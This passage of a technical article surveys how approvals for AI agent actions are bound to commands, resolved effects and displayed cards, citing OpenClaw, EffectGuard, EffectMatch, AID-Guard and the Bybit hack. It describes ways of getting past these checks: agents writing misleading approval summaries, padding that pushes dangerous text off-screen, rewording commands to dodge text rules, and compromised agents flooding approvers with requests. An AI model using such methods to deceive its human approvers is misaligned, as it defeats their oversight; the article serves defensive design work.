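OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, lets an agent in an isolated environment run commands on a real machine. Its documentation page for this feature, *Exec approvals*, describes a partial version of the broader manifest. For commands on a connected machine, an approval covers the exact arguments, the real path of the working directory, any environment settings in the request and, where applicable, the program's path.

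When the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to bind one local file, and refuses to run the command if that file changes between approval and execution. For `python migrate.py --db orders`, that would protect `migrate.py` but not the SQL files in `migrations` or another Python file that the script loads. The documentation mentions only the program's path, not a digest of its contents, so a new version of Python at the same path would presumably be allowed to run.

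The documentation calls the file binding "best-effort" and says it doesn't model every way an interpreter can load code. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to bind, it refuses to create the approval. This is sensible because an approval with an unknown gap would look just like a complete one, but it also means that some legitimate commands can't run with an approval at all.

Some commands, such as `python -c`, contain their code in the arguments instead of a script file, so binding the exact arguments already covers the code. An optional strict setting requires explicit approval for these commands even when the operator has put the interpreter on the list of trusted programs, and "allow always" doesn't add them to that list. Without this setting, trusting Python would mean trusting any program the agent writes.

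OpenClaw stores a plan of the command with the approval and runs the stored plan. OpenClaw rejects the run as a mismatch if the caller has since changed the command, working directory, agent or session.

An early 2026 security fix, OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden approval-bound node exec cwd handling*, refuses an approved run if its working directory is a symbolic link, which is a file system entry that points to another location. Without this check, whoever controls the link could point it elsewhere after approval, and an approved `./run.sh` could then run a different script even though the command text and directory path hadn't changed. The fix also replaces a relative program path with the real one before starting the program. It left bare names such as `python` alone, so the machine still looked those up at the time of the run. The current documentation refers to the program's path,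 which suggests that later versions have closed at least part of that gap.

### How often an approved command does more

Wang, whose seven-field token appeared earlier, also measured how often an unchanged command has a wider effect than its approval allows. The experiments used one coding agent, Claude Code, with 19 or 20 valid runs for each kind of failure. Wang describes the paper as a working draft that has not yet been submitted for review.

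In one experiment, a rule allowed exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. Before each commit, Git automatically ran a script, called a hook, that added all changed files to the commit, including a notes file the user hadn't selected. The notes ended up in the commit in 9 of 20 runs. In eight of those runs the model issued the approved command word for word, and in the ninth it added a harmless status command at the end.

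The figure of 9 in 20 depends more on which command the model chose than on the protection. In ten of the other runs, the model tried a narrower commit that named only the intended file, and Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the rule. In the last run, the model never tried to commit. The rule therefore blocked the more careful command and allowed the one with the wider effect, and every commit that went through included the notes.

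Two related experiments gave 20 out of 20. In one, a rule allowed the project's test command, and the command's script read a file that the rule didn't mention. In the other, a rule allowed `cat`, a standard program for displaying files, but PATH led to a different program of the same name that also changed a configuration file. In one of these runs, the model decided that it shouldn't use its read permission to write anything, but the substitute program had already changed the file.

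Wang built these environments to include the problem, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in real projects. The rates also depend on Wang's definition of what each approval allows. A developer who installed the hook might say that approving a commit includes approving the hook. In all the main runs, the model received summaries of earlier sessions, so the runs weren't fully independent.

To test the token, Wang took the recorded calls and checked which ones it would have blocked:

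| Case | Wider effect or reuse, without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A later session uses an earlier approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A hook adds a file to the commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The test command reads another file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| PATH leads to a different `cat` | 20 of 20 | Not tested |

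The token stops reuse by a helper agent because the agent's identity is one of its fields. The evidence for sessions is somewhat weaker, since Wang used an invented identifier for the earlier session instead of recording two real ones. For the commit, the token blocked only the run with the added status command, because the other eight had the right person, agent, session, tool and arguments. Wang also repeated the commit experiment with the token active. In one run, the token allowed the approved command and the hook added the notes again.

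### What a fuller manifest would catch

Comparing digests would not have stopped any of the last three cases, even if the manifest had included the hook, the test script and the resolved path of `cat`. Wang put the hook, the script and the substitute program in place before granting the approvals, so the digests at approval and execution would have matched. A fuller manifest catches changes made after the approval, such as a hook that somebody installs while the request is waiting.

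The extra fields can still help earlier, when the software decides whether to ask for approval and what to ask. In the `cat` case, the manifest would contain the path of a program outside the usual system directories, with a digest that matches no known version of `cat`. The software could use a simple rule to refuse it without analyzing what the program does. The executor could also avoid the search by using a fixed PATH of its own, as the migration manifest does.

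The hook is harder to handle. The software first has to know that Git runs hooks, because the command doesn't mention them. It could then include the hook's digest and tell the approver that a script will run before the commit. Dana would still have to read the script to learn that it adds files. Wang concludes that these cases require analyzing the likely effect before approval, and leaves that as an open problem. A simpler option is to remove the input by running the commit with hooks switched off. That works where the hook is a convenience, but many projects use hooks for checks that they don't want an agent to skip.

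The test command has the same problem on a larger scale. A test suite may load hundreds of files. A digest of the whole tree would fix the contents of them all, including the file that the test reads, but it wouldn't show anyone that the test reads it. Isolation would do more, because the read would fail if the executor gave the test command access only to the files it needs.

### Where the list has to stop

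The migration manifest has a digest for `/usr/bin/python3.12`, but Python loads its standard library from other files, and those depend on system libraries, which depend on the operating system. Listing every file separately would be impractical, so build engineers identify the environment as a whole. VirtusLab's *6.3.9 Remote Executor Environments and Isolation* recommends a versioned description of everything outside the declared inputs, including the system image, installed libraries, certificates, time zone and network policy. It warns against identifying the environment by a label that can be reassigned to a different one.

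For the shop, this means running migrations in a container and adding one field to the manifest for the container image's digest. A label such as "latest" wouldn't work, because it refers to a different image after each update. A security update to the image would then invalidate any unused approval. This hardly matters for an approval that expires in fifteen minutes, but a grant meant to last for weeks would end at the next update, and someone would have to decide whether binding the image is worth that interruption.

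A reasonable rule is that the software should record or freeze any further input that someone could change between approval and execution, if the change could alter the outcome in a way the approver would care about. The time zone might meet these conditions for a job that deletes last month's records, but not for one that renames a column.

Some inputs matter but can't go on the list. The executor can't hash a bank's or cloud provider's software, so it can only record the account and the interface version and trust the provider for the rest. The contents of the database are a problem because they can change after approval. Suppose one of the SQL files deletes all abandoned orders. There may be twelve when Dana approves it and forty thousand when it runs, because another program has marked them as abandoned by mistake, yet every field in the manifest still matches. Adding a digest of the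 data would prevent this, but then each new customer order would invalidate the approval, and on a busy day the migration might never run.

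## The case for binding the effect instead of the call

When Dana approves the deletion of twelve abandoned orders, she cares about those orders, not about which script deletes them or the thousands of other rows that a digest of the whole database would cover. The third approach therefore binds her approval to the resolved effect, the concrete change an action would make once software has looked up every name, default and pointer. Here that is a list of twelve order numbers to delete. New customer orders don't change the list, so her approval stays valid. If forty thousand orders match by the time the migration runs, the list is different and the executor refuses to proceed.

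An email makes a simpler example. Suppose the shop's agent proposes this call:

```
send_email(to="current-recipients", template="price-change")
```

The name "current-recipients" refers to a mailing list, which holds 40 wholesale customers when Dana approves the call. Half an hour later, before the email goes out, a colleague imports 3,000 retail customers into the list. The call hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, and the email with the wholesale prices goes to all 3,040 customers.

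Suppose instead that nobody touches the list, but the agent rewrites the call to give the 40 addresses one by one. The same people would get the same email, but the executor refuses because the digest is different. Exact-call binding allows the first change and stops the second, which is the opposite of what Dana would want. A digest of the 40 addresses and the text of the email would stop the first change and allow the second.

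### Approving what the call resolves to

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the term "stale consent" for cases like the growing list. After approval, an alias can expand differently, a query can return different rows, a tool can fill in a different default, or a pointer such as "latest draft" can refer to a different draft.

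The paper's remedy is EffectGuard, a wrapper around an agent's tools that works with any model. It first dry-runs a risky action to work out the effect without carrying it out, then asks the person to approve that effect. Immediately before execution, it checks that the effect about to happen lies within the approved one, a condition called subsumption. The check passes if one of the 40 customers has left the list, because the other 39 emails were already approved, but it fails if a forty-first recipient has been added.

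Comparing two digests can't settle that question, because it shows only whether two records are equal. The software has to keep the approved effect and compare it with the new one field by field. It then needs the digest only to check that nobody has altered the stored copy.

The experiments covered four controlled domains with changing state, four API designs, and tool calls that real language models proposed. Approval at the level of the tool, the session or the arguments let an unsafe, broadened effect through in 7.8% of the 1,377 valid proposals, or about 107. EffectGuard let none through. Recording the arguments more exactly probably wouldn't have helped much, since the problem was what the arguments referred to.

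Two other designs did better than plain argument approval. Snapshot locking, which ties the approval to the state at the time, also prevented every unsafe effect, but it refused harmless cases in which the effect hadn't broadened, while EffectGuard refused none of those. Resolved-argument approval, which replaces names in the arguments with the values they stand for, worked well where it applied. However, it applied to only 49.0% of cases and still let unsafe effects through where a pointer moved or a default changed.

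The 7.8% figure depends on the mix of tools. APIs that accept names to look up later produced substantially more openings for stale consent than APIs that accept concrete values. This suggests that anyone who can change the tool could easily reduce those openings, for example by having `send_email` accept addresses instead of the name of a list. The perfect score depends on a correct dry run, which is easier to arrange in a controlled domain than in a company's real systems.

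### Computing and comparing effects

A dry run only predicts what a change will do. Databases allow a stronger check because they can make the change provisionally. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that makes the change and inspects it before keeping it or rolling it back.

In their example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a row changes, and this one adds a notification. The approved outcome A and the actual outcome E are then:

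```
A = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid }

E = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid,
      insert notification for 4711 }
```

Before running the command, EffectMatch checks every route by which it could leave a lasting change. EffectMatch must be able to observe or block each route, and it stops if it finds one it can't classify. It then runs the command in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. Audit records inside the transaction list both writes. Because E contains an item that A lacks, EffectMatch undoes both writes, even though the command reported success. It also saves the refusal so that later steps don't start reconciling an unpaid invoice.

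EffectMatch returns "exact" if A and E contain the same items the same number of times, "diverged" if they differ, and "indeterminate" if it can't establish that it observed the whole effect. It doesn't treat "indeterminate" as success.

How much an exact match proves depends on the level of detail compared. One setting compares only the kind of operation, the table and the number of writes, so an update to invoice 4712 looks the same as one to invoice 4711. An approval meant to cover one invoice needs a finer setting, which also compares individual records and their values.

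The application works out A from the task, the current data and its business rules. For a request to cancel the unshipped items in an order, it uses the rules to select the items and calculate the refund. E comes from the database, so the agent supplies neither A nor E. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the agent could derive A from its own call, the check would amount to the agent vouching for itself.

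Researchers tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks, writing the approved outcomes by hand without reference to what the agent did. It let every correct run through and refused all 39 combinations of task and planted fault, each tested three times. On 206 public tasks, it preserved the correct runs and stopped every incorrect change tested. The work is a preprint and the researchers chose the faults, so the results confirm only that the comparison catches the kinds of error it was built for. Writing the specifications takes the most work, and the tests don't show how well an ordinary company would do it.

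Software can't roll back a sent email. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) points out that later log entries can record or compensate for an outside effect but can't undo it. Sending confidential data to an outside service is also such an effect, even through a tool that nominally only reads. For these actions, the software has to decide based on a prediction. If a payment service's reply is then lost, EffectMatch halts the automatic steps that would follow, because a blind retry might pay twice.

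### One action written many ways

EffectGuard and EffectMatch deal mainly with calls that do more than the approver expected. *CAVA* (Zexun Wang, 2026) starts from calls that look different but do the same thing. For example, a coding agent can upload work to a shared repository with `git push origin main` or `bash -c "git push origin main"`, and the two calls have different digests.

CAVA stands for Canonical Action Verification and Attestation. It captures the raw event, normalizes it into a standard action object, looks for risky patterns such as a public link to private data, and computes a fingerprint. It then binds the approval to that fingerprint and closes the record with the outcome. An optional last step adds a signature or other outside evidence. (The preprint calls this a six-stage protocol and lists seven stages.) For the push, the object might look like this:

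```
{
  "schema_version": "osuite.cavav1",
  "runtime": "bash",
  "adapter": "codex-hook",
  "executable": "git",
  "operation": "push",
  "category": "deployment",
  "systems_touched": ["github"],
  "reversible": false,
  "target": "main"
}
```

The fingerprint is a hash of selected fields, so both ways of writing the push can produce the same one.

Zexun Wang argues in a preprint that binding an approval to raw text is not enough, because someone can rewrite an action so that a rule tied to the old text no longer applies. Wang presents this as a proposition but calls it "a systems observation" and not a cryptographic theorem. The argument is convincing for rules that forbid or flag particular text. It is weaker for an approval that permits only one exact text, because rewriting the command then triggers another approval prompt instead of bypassing the check.

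CAVA scored 1.000 on all nine measures of a benchmark with 384 variants of 96 scenarios, while a rule based on raw text scored zero on most of them. Zexun Wang, who built the benchmark, works for the company behind a commercial product that uses CAVA. Wang describes the scores as regression evidence, not as a claim about all systems. The production parsers, which handle much of the action recognition, aren't public.

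CAVA also doesn't capture the resolved effect. Its target for a push is a branch, a named line of work whose contents can change. If the agent adds a commit after the approval, the object above stays the same, but the push uploads something new. CAVA would help with the email that lists 40 addresses one by one only if a parser could identify them as the members of "current-recipients", and the parser would then be doing what EffectGuard does.

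### Checking when the change becomes permanent

Something can change between the last check and the action, however the software works out the effect. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. A compromised component could swap the attachment just before the mail provider accepts the request. In AID-Guard, the component that holds the provider's credentials reloads the approved request and sends it unchanged.

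If the approval depends on something that can change, AID-Guard requires the provider to check it as part of the action. The provider can use a lock or an ETag, a label that a web service gives to one version of a resource. Suppose the shop's mail service let callers send only if the mailing list was still at version 12. The import would create version 13, and the send would fail without anyone comparing 3,040 addresses.

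If a reply is lost, AID-Guard treats the approval as used until the provider confirms a result or certifies that nothing happened. A provider that certifies nothing happened must also reject the original request if it arrives late. Otherwise, the delayed request and its replacement could both go through on one approval.

In tests with a fully compromised agent, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. But its strictest profile, which accepts only exact manifests, reduced useful work on harmless tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the agent completed nine or ten more harmless tasks under a more flexible profile than under an exact one, and Tong and colleagues saw no unsafe effects in 864 runs. These figures come from a prototype in a preprint, but they suggest that a design can bind approvals too tightly to be useful,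 which is the practical argument for effect-level approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a more general rule called commit-time authorization. When a change becomes permanent, the service must hold at least one complete justification for it: an approval still in force, current values for the facts the approval depended on, finished prerequisites, a match with the exact effect, and permission to use the chosen route.

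The signed facts used to authorize a change must all belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force and version 8 is current, so a service that checks those two facts separately would accept the change, even though no approval in force covers version 8. Commit-time authorization rejects the combination because every signed fact is labeled with the justification it belongs to.

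The service performs this check and the change in one indivisible step. When a separate service handles approvals, that service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact effect. If Dana withdraws her approval after the reservation goes out, the change can still happen until the reservation expires. Santos-Grueiro has machine-checked proofs for the rule, but they assume that every protected change passes through the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

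Santos-Grueiro defines an exact effect as an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest of the content. This is closer to a fully specified request than to all the consequences of that request, so catching the extra notification for invoice 4711 would still require something like EffectMatch.

The same preprint has the best evidence on how approvals fail in released products. It collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments that the display left out, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as a script or a security policy. An exact manifest with execution inputs would have caught most of the 17, so the advisories give only modest support to the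 case for resolved effects. They may also undercount the problem, because nobody files an advisory when a tool works as designed, as an email tool does when it sends to a mailing list that has grown since the approval.

### Who writes the resolver

The main objection to binding effects is that each tool needs a resolver, the code that turns a call into its effect, and everyone has to trust that code. In AID-Guard, the people who run the system write a contract for each operation, and the resolvers belong to the trusted core, so a fault in one can break the guarantees. CAVA depends on its parsers in the same way.

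The work is smaller if it covers only tools that change something. Netresearch's *ADR-122* (2026) records a decision to postpone a general contract for such tools in TYPO3's agent feature, because all 44 built-in tools only read data when the decision was made. The feature has since gained two tools that write data, and it now produces a preview when a run pauses for approval, but it still has no general contract. The shop could likewise start with refunds, emails and price changes, and use exact-call binding for its other tools.

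Shell commands are a harder case, because a command can run any program and no method can predict the effects of every program. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a command's scripts and configuration to predict only which of six classes of effect it will have, such as writing files or using the network. The prediction and its sources go into a sealed record before anyone approves the command. In 17 test workflows, the predictions included an average of 92.6% of the classes that occurred, and 94.1% of the predicted classes occurred. The number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3.

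A class of effect is much less specific than a resolved effect. "Writes files" would be a correct prediction for the Git commit in the previous section, but Dana wouldn't learn from it that a hook was about to add her notes. EffectMatch avoids this problem by refusing most of what a shell allows. On the PostgreSQL database, it accepts only supported statements and fixed operations. For an arbitrary script, fixing the inputs and running it in a container is still more dependable.

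A resolver can also be wrong, and hashing its summary with SHA-256 doesn't reveal the error. Suppose the shop's email tool has an optional `bcc` argument for hidden recipients, which the resolver mistakenly ignores. If the agent adds a hidden recipient after Dana approves, the executor runs the same resolver, gets the same 40 addresses and finds a matching digest. EffectMatch is less exposed to this problem because A and E come from different sources, but the business rules behind A can also be wrong.

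### Hashing the call and the effect together

The hidden recipient gets through only because the digest leaves out the call. The manifest can include both:

```
{
  "call": {
    "tool": "send_email",
    "to": "current-recipients",
    "template": "price-change"
  },
  "resolver": "email-effects 2.1",
  "effect": {
    "recipients": ["ana@...", "ben@...", "..."],
    "body_sha256": "4e2b..."
  }
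}
```

Adding `bcc` changes the call and importing 3,000 customers changes the effect, so either one now changes the digest. The manifest should include the resolver's version because an update could change what the summary means. If the resolver misses something in the call Dana approved, the digest won't reveal it, but it still prevents anyone from exploiting the gap by substituting another call.

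Other designs combine the two similarly. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) allows a call only if the authority for its protected fields, its exact effect and making the call refers to the same action manifest. The example code in UT Austin's slides prepares an exact intent from a snapshot of the data, asks a person to approve the intent's digest, and checks that nothing has changed before going ahead.

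Binding the effect alone has one advantage that the combined digest lacks. With the combined digest, if the agent writes out the 40 addresses, the call no longer matches and the executor refuses an email Dana would have accepted. The software can avoid that refusal by running the stored call instead of the agent's new version, as ASU does. It could also send the email to the 40 stored addresses without checking the list again, which would make the import harmless. But a customer who had unsubscribed in the meantime would still receive the email, so the executor has to check the list again.

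## The case that the display matters as much as the hash

Suppose the manifest for the shop's email holds the call, everything it reads and the full list of recipients, and the executor refuses anything that differs by a byte. Dana can still approve the wrong email, because she reads an approval card instead of the manifest. The digest is 64 hexadecimal characters, and she can't tell from it who will get the email. If the card misdescribes the email, the hash binds her approval to something she misunderstood.

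Dana's decision depends on the card that the software draws from the manifest, and comparing digests doesn't check whether the card is accurate.

In some systems the agent writes the card itself. Kodathala and colleagues call this a narrated card. In their Tamarin analysis, it passed the test that the user's device had signed the digest of the executed action, but failed the test that the user had approved that action.

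Attackers already exploit this gap. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of attacks called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker fills the approval prompt with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view, or gets the agent to write a misleading summary.

The remedy is trusted rendering, which requires trusted code to compute the whole card from the manifest that the software hashes, except for one area that the code marks as the agent's own words. Different manifests must also produce different cards, so R(m1) = R(m2) only if m1 = m2.

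A test of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, shows why the second demand is necessary. MCP lets a tool's server ask the user a question, and the software passes on whatever the server writes. Kodathala and colleagues set up two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, that produced byte-identical requests to the user. Both went through after the user accepted. The MCP specification directs sensitive questions to a different mode, so the weakness lies in using the tested mode for approvals.

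Trusted code also needs a reliable source for what it displays. Such a source is harder to find in a web browser, where an agent clicks on elements that the page's owner has labeled. A button labeled "Save draft" might submit a payment. Irshad and colleagues' Verifiable Action Card therefore ignores labels and reads the recipient, amount, file and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't restyle or cover it, and the browser checks the action again just before submitting.

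In tests of five language models on 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 0% of cases with the card. Without it, they succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases according to the preprint's abstract, or 80% to 100% according to its introduction. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, with no false blocks. Software stood in for the person who confirms, so the figures don't measure how often people would read the card correctly.

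### How ASU draws its card

The previous section described a resolver that overlooked an email's hidden recipients. ASU, whose protocol an earlier section covers, would draw a card for such an email roughly like this, with invented contents:

```
SEND to "ana@...", "archive@..."
Risk: 2 recipients, 1 for the first time

Arguments
  arg.to:    "ana@..."           [recipient]
  arg.bcc:   "archive@..."       [recipient]
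  arg.body:  "Dear Ana, ..."     [text]

Agent's explanation (untrusted)
  Sending the new prices to Ana.
```

The title lists every target in the call (every recipient, account, web address and file path), so a blind-copied recipient appears as prominently as the main one. The gateway also checks whether each target is new.

Values appear in quotation marks with their types. Otherwise, the text "true" and the logical value true would look the same, even though a tool might treat them differently.

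The prefix "arg." marks names that came from the call. Without it, an agent might be able to pass an argument called "Target" or "Verified by client", which Dana could mistake for a label from the gateway.

Thousands of blank characters in an argument could push a harmful command off the screen. ASU replaces a run of blanks with a marker that gives the count, and shows other unusual characters as visible codes. It shortens long values, but adds a warning and a control for expanding them. The card also flags any command that contains its own code, such as `python -c`.

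The agent's explanation stays collapsed until the user opens it. The page never redraws a card that is already on the screen, so the details can't change just as the user taps "approve".

ASU also prints the digest on the card. The digest alone would make any two cards differ, so requiring different cards is useful only if the fields a person reads must also differ. This requirement is hardest to meet for the fuller manifests of the earlier sections. A line such as `migrate.py: 7d1a...` identifies the script exactly, but Dana would learn more from the script itself or a list of changes since she last reviewed it.

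Developers mostly have to write such a card themselves. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks on which developers build agents, and found that only OpenClaw's card makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of what it shows. They read the code and documentation but did not run the products.

### What the experiments measured

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card with 609 pairs of a harmless task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each pair, the agent asked for approval of the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user wanted. They ran the pairs with two simulated approvers, one that compares the whole card with the task and one that believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

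| Approver | Narrated card | ASU's card | ASU's card without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The 0.03 is a best case because the comparing approver checks the card against the gateway's own rendering of the correct action, which no person could do. All the attacks in that 0.03 were actions the policy allows without asking, such as fetching a web page. The result therefore shows that the card contains enough information to spot the attacks, but it doesn't show whether a person would spot them.

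For the approver that believed the agent's text, the card made no difference until the team removed the explanation. This suggests leaving the explanation out, at least when the other fields make the action clear. But if Dana doesn't recognize a command, she may need an explanation of its purpose, and the agent may be the only source.

A third simulated approver, from the grant tests, reads the main fields but sometimes overlooks a change. In separate scripted attacks, a false description always deceived it on a narrated card and did so 10% of the time on ASU's card. The team also used this approver to compare ASU's card with one that showed only the payee and amount, as a bank might for a payment. When the agent's descriptions were truthful, 20% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card left out the subject, text and extra recipients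 of emails, so the two fields that are enough for a bank transfer are too few for an agent with many tools.

Some products already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. One attack added a blind-copy recipient to an email the user had asked for. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the added recipient, and all 15 refused it when they read ASU's card.

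The models refused 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. The lowest refusal rate for any model rose from 13% to 90%. Some attacks had descriptions identical to those of harmless requests, so no approver could have told them apart, and the low rates on descriptions don't show that the models reasoned badly. When the models also had the card, the explanation didn't mislead them as it did the simulated approver that believed the agent. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

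The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they read only the description. The team had filled message bodies with placeholders such as `<report placeholder>` to avoid using real content, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the models' stated reason was that they would be sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the success against attacks. If every refused attack whose stated reason mentioned a placeholder counted as missed, the success rate against attacks would still be 92%.

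A more complete card gives approvers more to object to, and people might also reject a correct email because its raw contents look odd. No people took part in these tests, the requests were few and hand-written, and the preprint is unreviewed. The language-model results are good evidence about automated approvers, but they can't show how carefully Dana would read a card at the end of a long day.

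### Asking until someone says yes

An accurate card doesn't stop an agent from sending more requests. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a compromised agent that sent up to 30 different attack requests in one session to the approver that sometimes overlooks changes. Without limits on requests, the agent always got at least one approved. With ASU's limits, it did so 45% to 60% of the time.

ASU allows one waiting card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, limits each session to six calls a minute, and locks out an agent after three refusals. A rough calculation shows why this isn't enough. If an approver overlooks the problem on one harmful card in five, the chance of approving at least one of three such cards is

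```
1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49
```

Limits reduce the number of attempts, but only a more careful approver or a clearer card reduces each attempt's chance of success. Most products lack even the limits. The team could test this in seven runtimes, and none capped the number of waiting requests.

Asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous actions. In another simulation, the team assumed that each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the software asked about everything and in 62% when it never asked. The rate was 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, but actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking of these policies depends on the assumptions about fatigue, so the figures don't show which policy is best.

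### Bybit and the unreadable transaction

ASU shows its card on the user's phone because an attacker may control the agent's machine. In the experiments, a similar trusted card on the agent's own machine produced the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The other three differed because only ASU offered grants, so the phone itself added nothing measurable. However, the simulated attackers never took control of the machine's display, so the tests couldn't have shown the benefit the phone is meant to provide.

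Attackers controlled a display in the theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February 2025. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. In October, MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reported that the thieves had converted all of the money into cash by September.

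The money was in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction. They reviewed and signed transactions in Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports an interim finding by the forensic firm Sygnia that the attackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert a malicious script. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the attack.

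Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) examined the script in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. When one of Bybit's signers was about to sign, the script replaced the transaction with another, obtained the signature, and then restored the original details. Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed the intended transfer throughout. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays a matching account from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last and said the address and data on the page looked correct to him.

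Zhou also had a second device, a hardware wallet, which holds the signing key and has its own screen. He said he didn't check the transaction on it before signing. If he had, and if the device supported structured messages, it could have shown him something like this, with long values shortened here:

```
to:         0x9622...7242
value:      0
data:       0xa9059cbb0000...bdd077f6...
operation:  1
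```

The important field is the last one. Its value, 1, stands for "delegatecall", which runs another program with the wallet's own authority. The data looked like an ordinary transfer of zero tokens, but the "transfer" function in the program it called replaced the wallet's code with the attackers'. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of a similar form in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it.

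The binding between signature and transaction worked. The wallet's code checked the signatures against the exact transaction it received, then ran it. Requiring several signers didn't help either, because they all relied on the same altered web application.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security firm published before the forensic findings, recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. A script on that computer computes the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. This gives a person a good reason to read a hash, but the check is useful only if the second computer also shows what the transaction does.

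### Standards for readable signing

The structured message above follows EIP-712, an Ethereum standard that lets a wallet display named fields instead of a string of arbitrary bytes. In Bybit's case, the "data" field contained another call in encoded form. Rivas and colleagues point out that EIP-712 doesn't tell a wallet how to decode such nested calls, and call for new standards that do.

ERC-7730, a later proposal, addresses this by letting developers supply files that describe how a wallet should label and format a transaction's fields. The wallet must trust the description file, much as the executor must trust a resolver. A wrong file would produce a clear but misleading card, so wallets need a way to decide whose files to accept.

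Rivas and colleagues' main recommendation is simpler. Bybit mostly needed to make transfers, and a wallet limited to transfers could have described each one in readable fields, without supporting delegatecall. The shop can do the same with its agent. Dana can't easily judge a card that shows `bash -c` followed by forty lines of code, even if every character is accurate. If the agent instead has a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, she can read the card in a few seconds.

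### Cards that leave something out

A card can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the display. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) records such a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.11. When a command started a wrapper, a program that in turn runs a shell command, OpenClaw's approval prompt showed only the shell command, although the machine would run the wrapper too. An attacker who could place a wrapper on the machine could therefore have it run under an approval for harmless-looking text. The entry rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10, which is high severity.

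A digest of the full command wouldn't have caught this, because the command didn't change between approval and execution. The fix is to display what the executor will run, rather than a part the software extracted to make the card easier to read. Kodathala and colleagues later reviewed version 2026.10.3 and rated its card well for handling invisible characters and long text.

The sample code for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 for agents that shop on a user's behalf, has a display gap. Under AP2, the merchant signs the final contents of the cart. The user then approves two records called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing a hash of the signed cart. A component called the Trusted Surface shows the mandates to the user and obtains consent.

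In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, AP2's checks withstood every attack on the binding. But the sample card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the binding uses a separate identifier, so two payees with the same name and different identifiers could produce the same card. The sample code also doesn't limit the name's length or reveal invisible characters. The team describes this as a gap in the sample code, not a break of the signed mandates.

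Showing the identifier as well would make the two cards different, but most people wouldn't recognize a merchant's identifier. The Trusted Surface would be more useful if it showed a verified name for that identifier and warned the user about a first payment to it. The European Banking Authority was asked which part of a payee's identifier a payment code must cover, which is a question about the binding. The question of what the display must show needs an equally precise answer.

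Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, list accurate display by the Trusted Surface as a security requirement that each deployment has to meet, because AP2's signatures can't ensure it. Their preprint catalogs 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so they demonstrated those eight on a system they built.

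Many of the threats arise before there is anything to display. AP2's signatures don't protect the product listings and messages from which an agent assembles a cart, and Aviv and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden instructions changed how a shopping agent ranked products. If such an agent picks an overpriced kettle for Dana, the card can give the right price, merchant and model, but it won't show her the cheaper kettles the agent ignored. Improving the card or the hash wouldn't fix that.

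### Whether to hash what the approver was told

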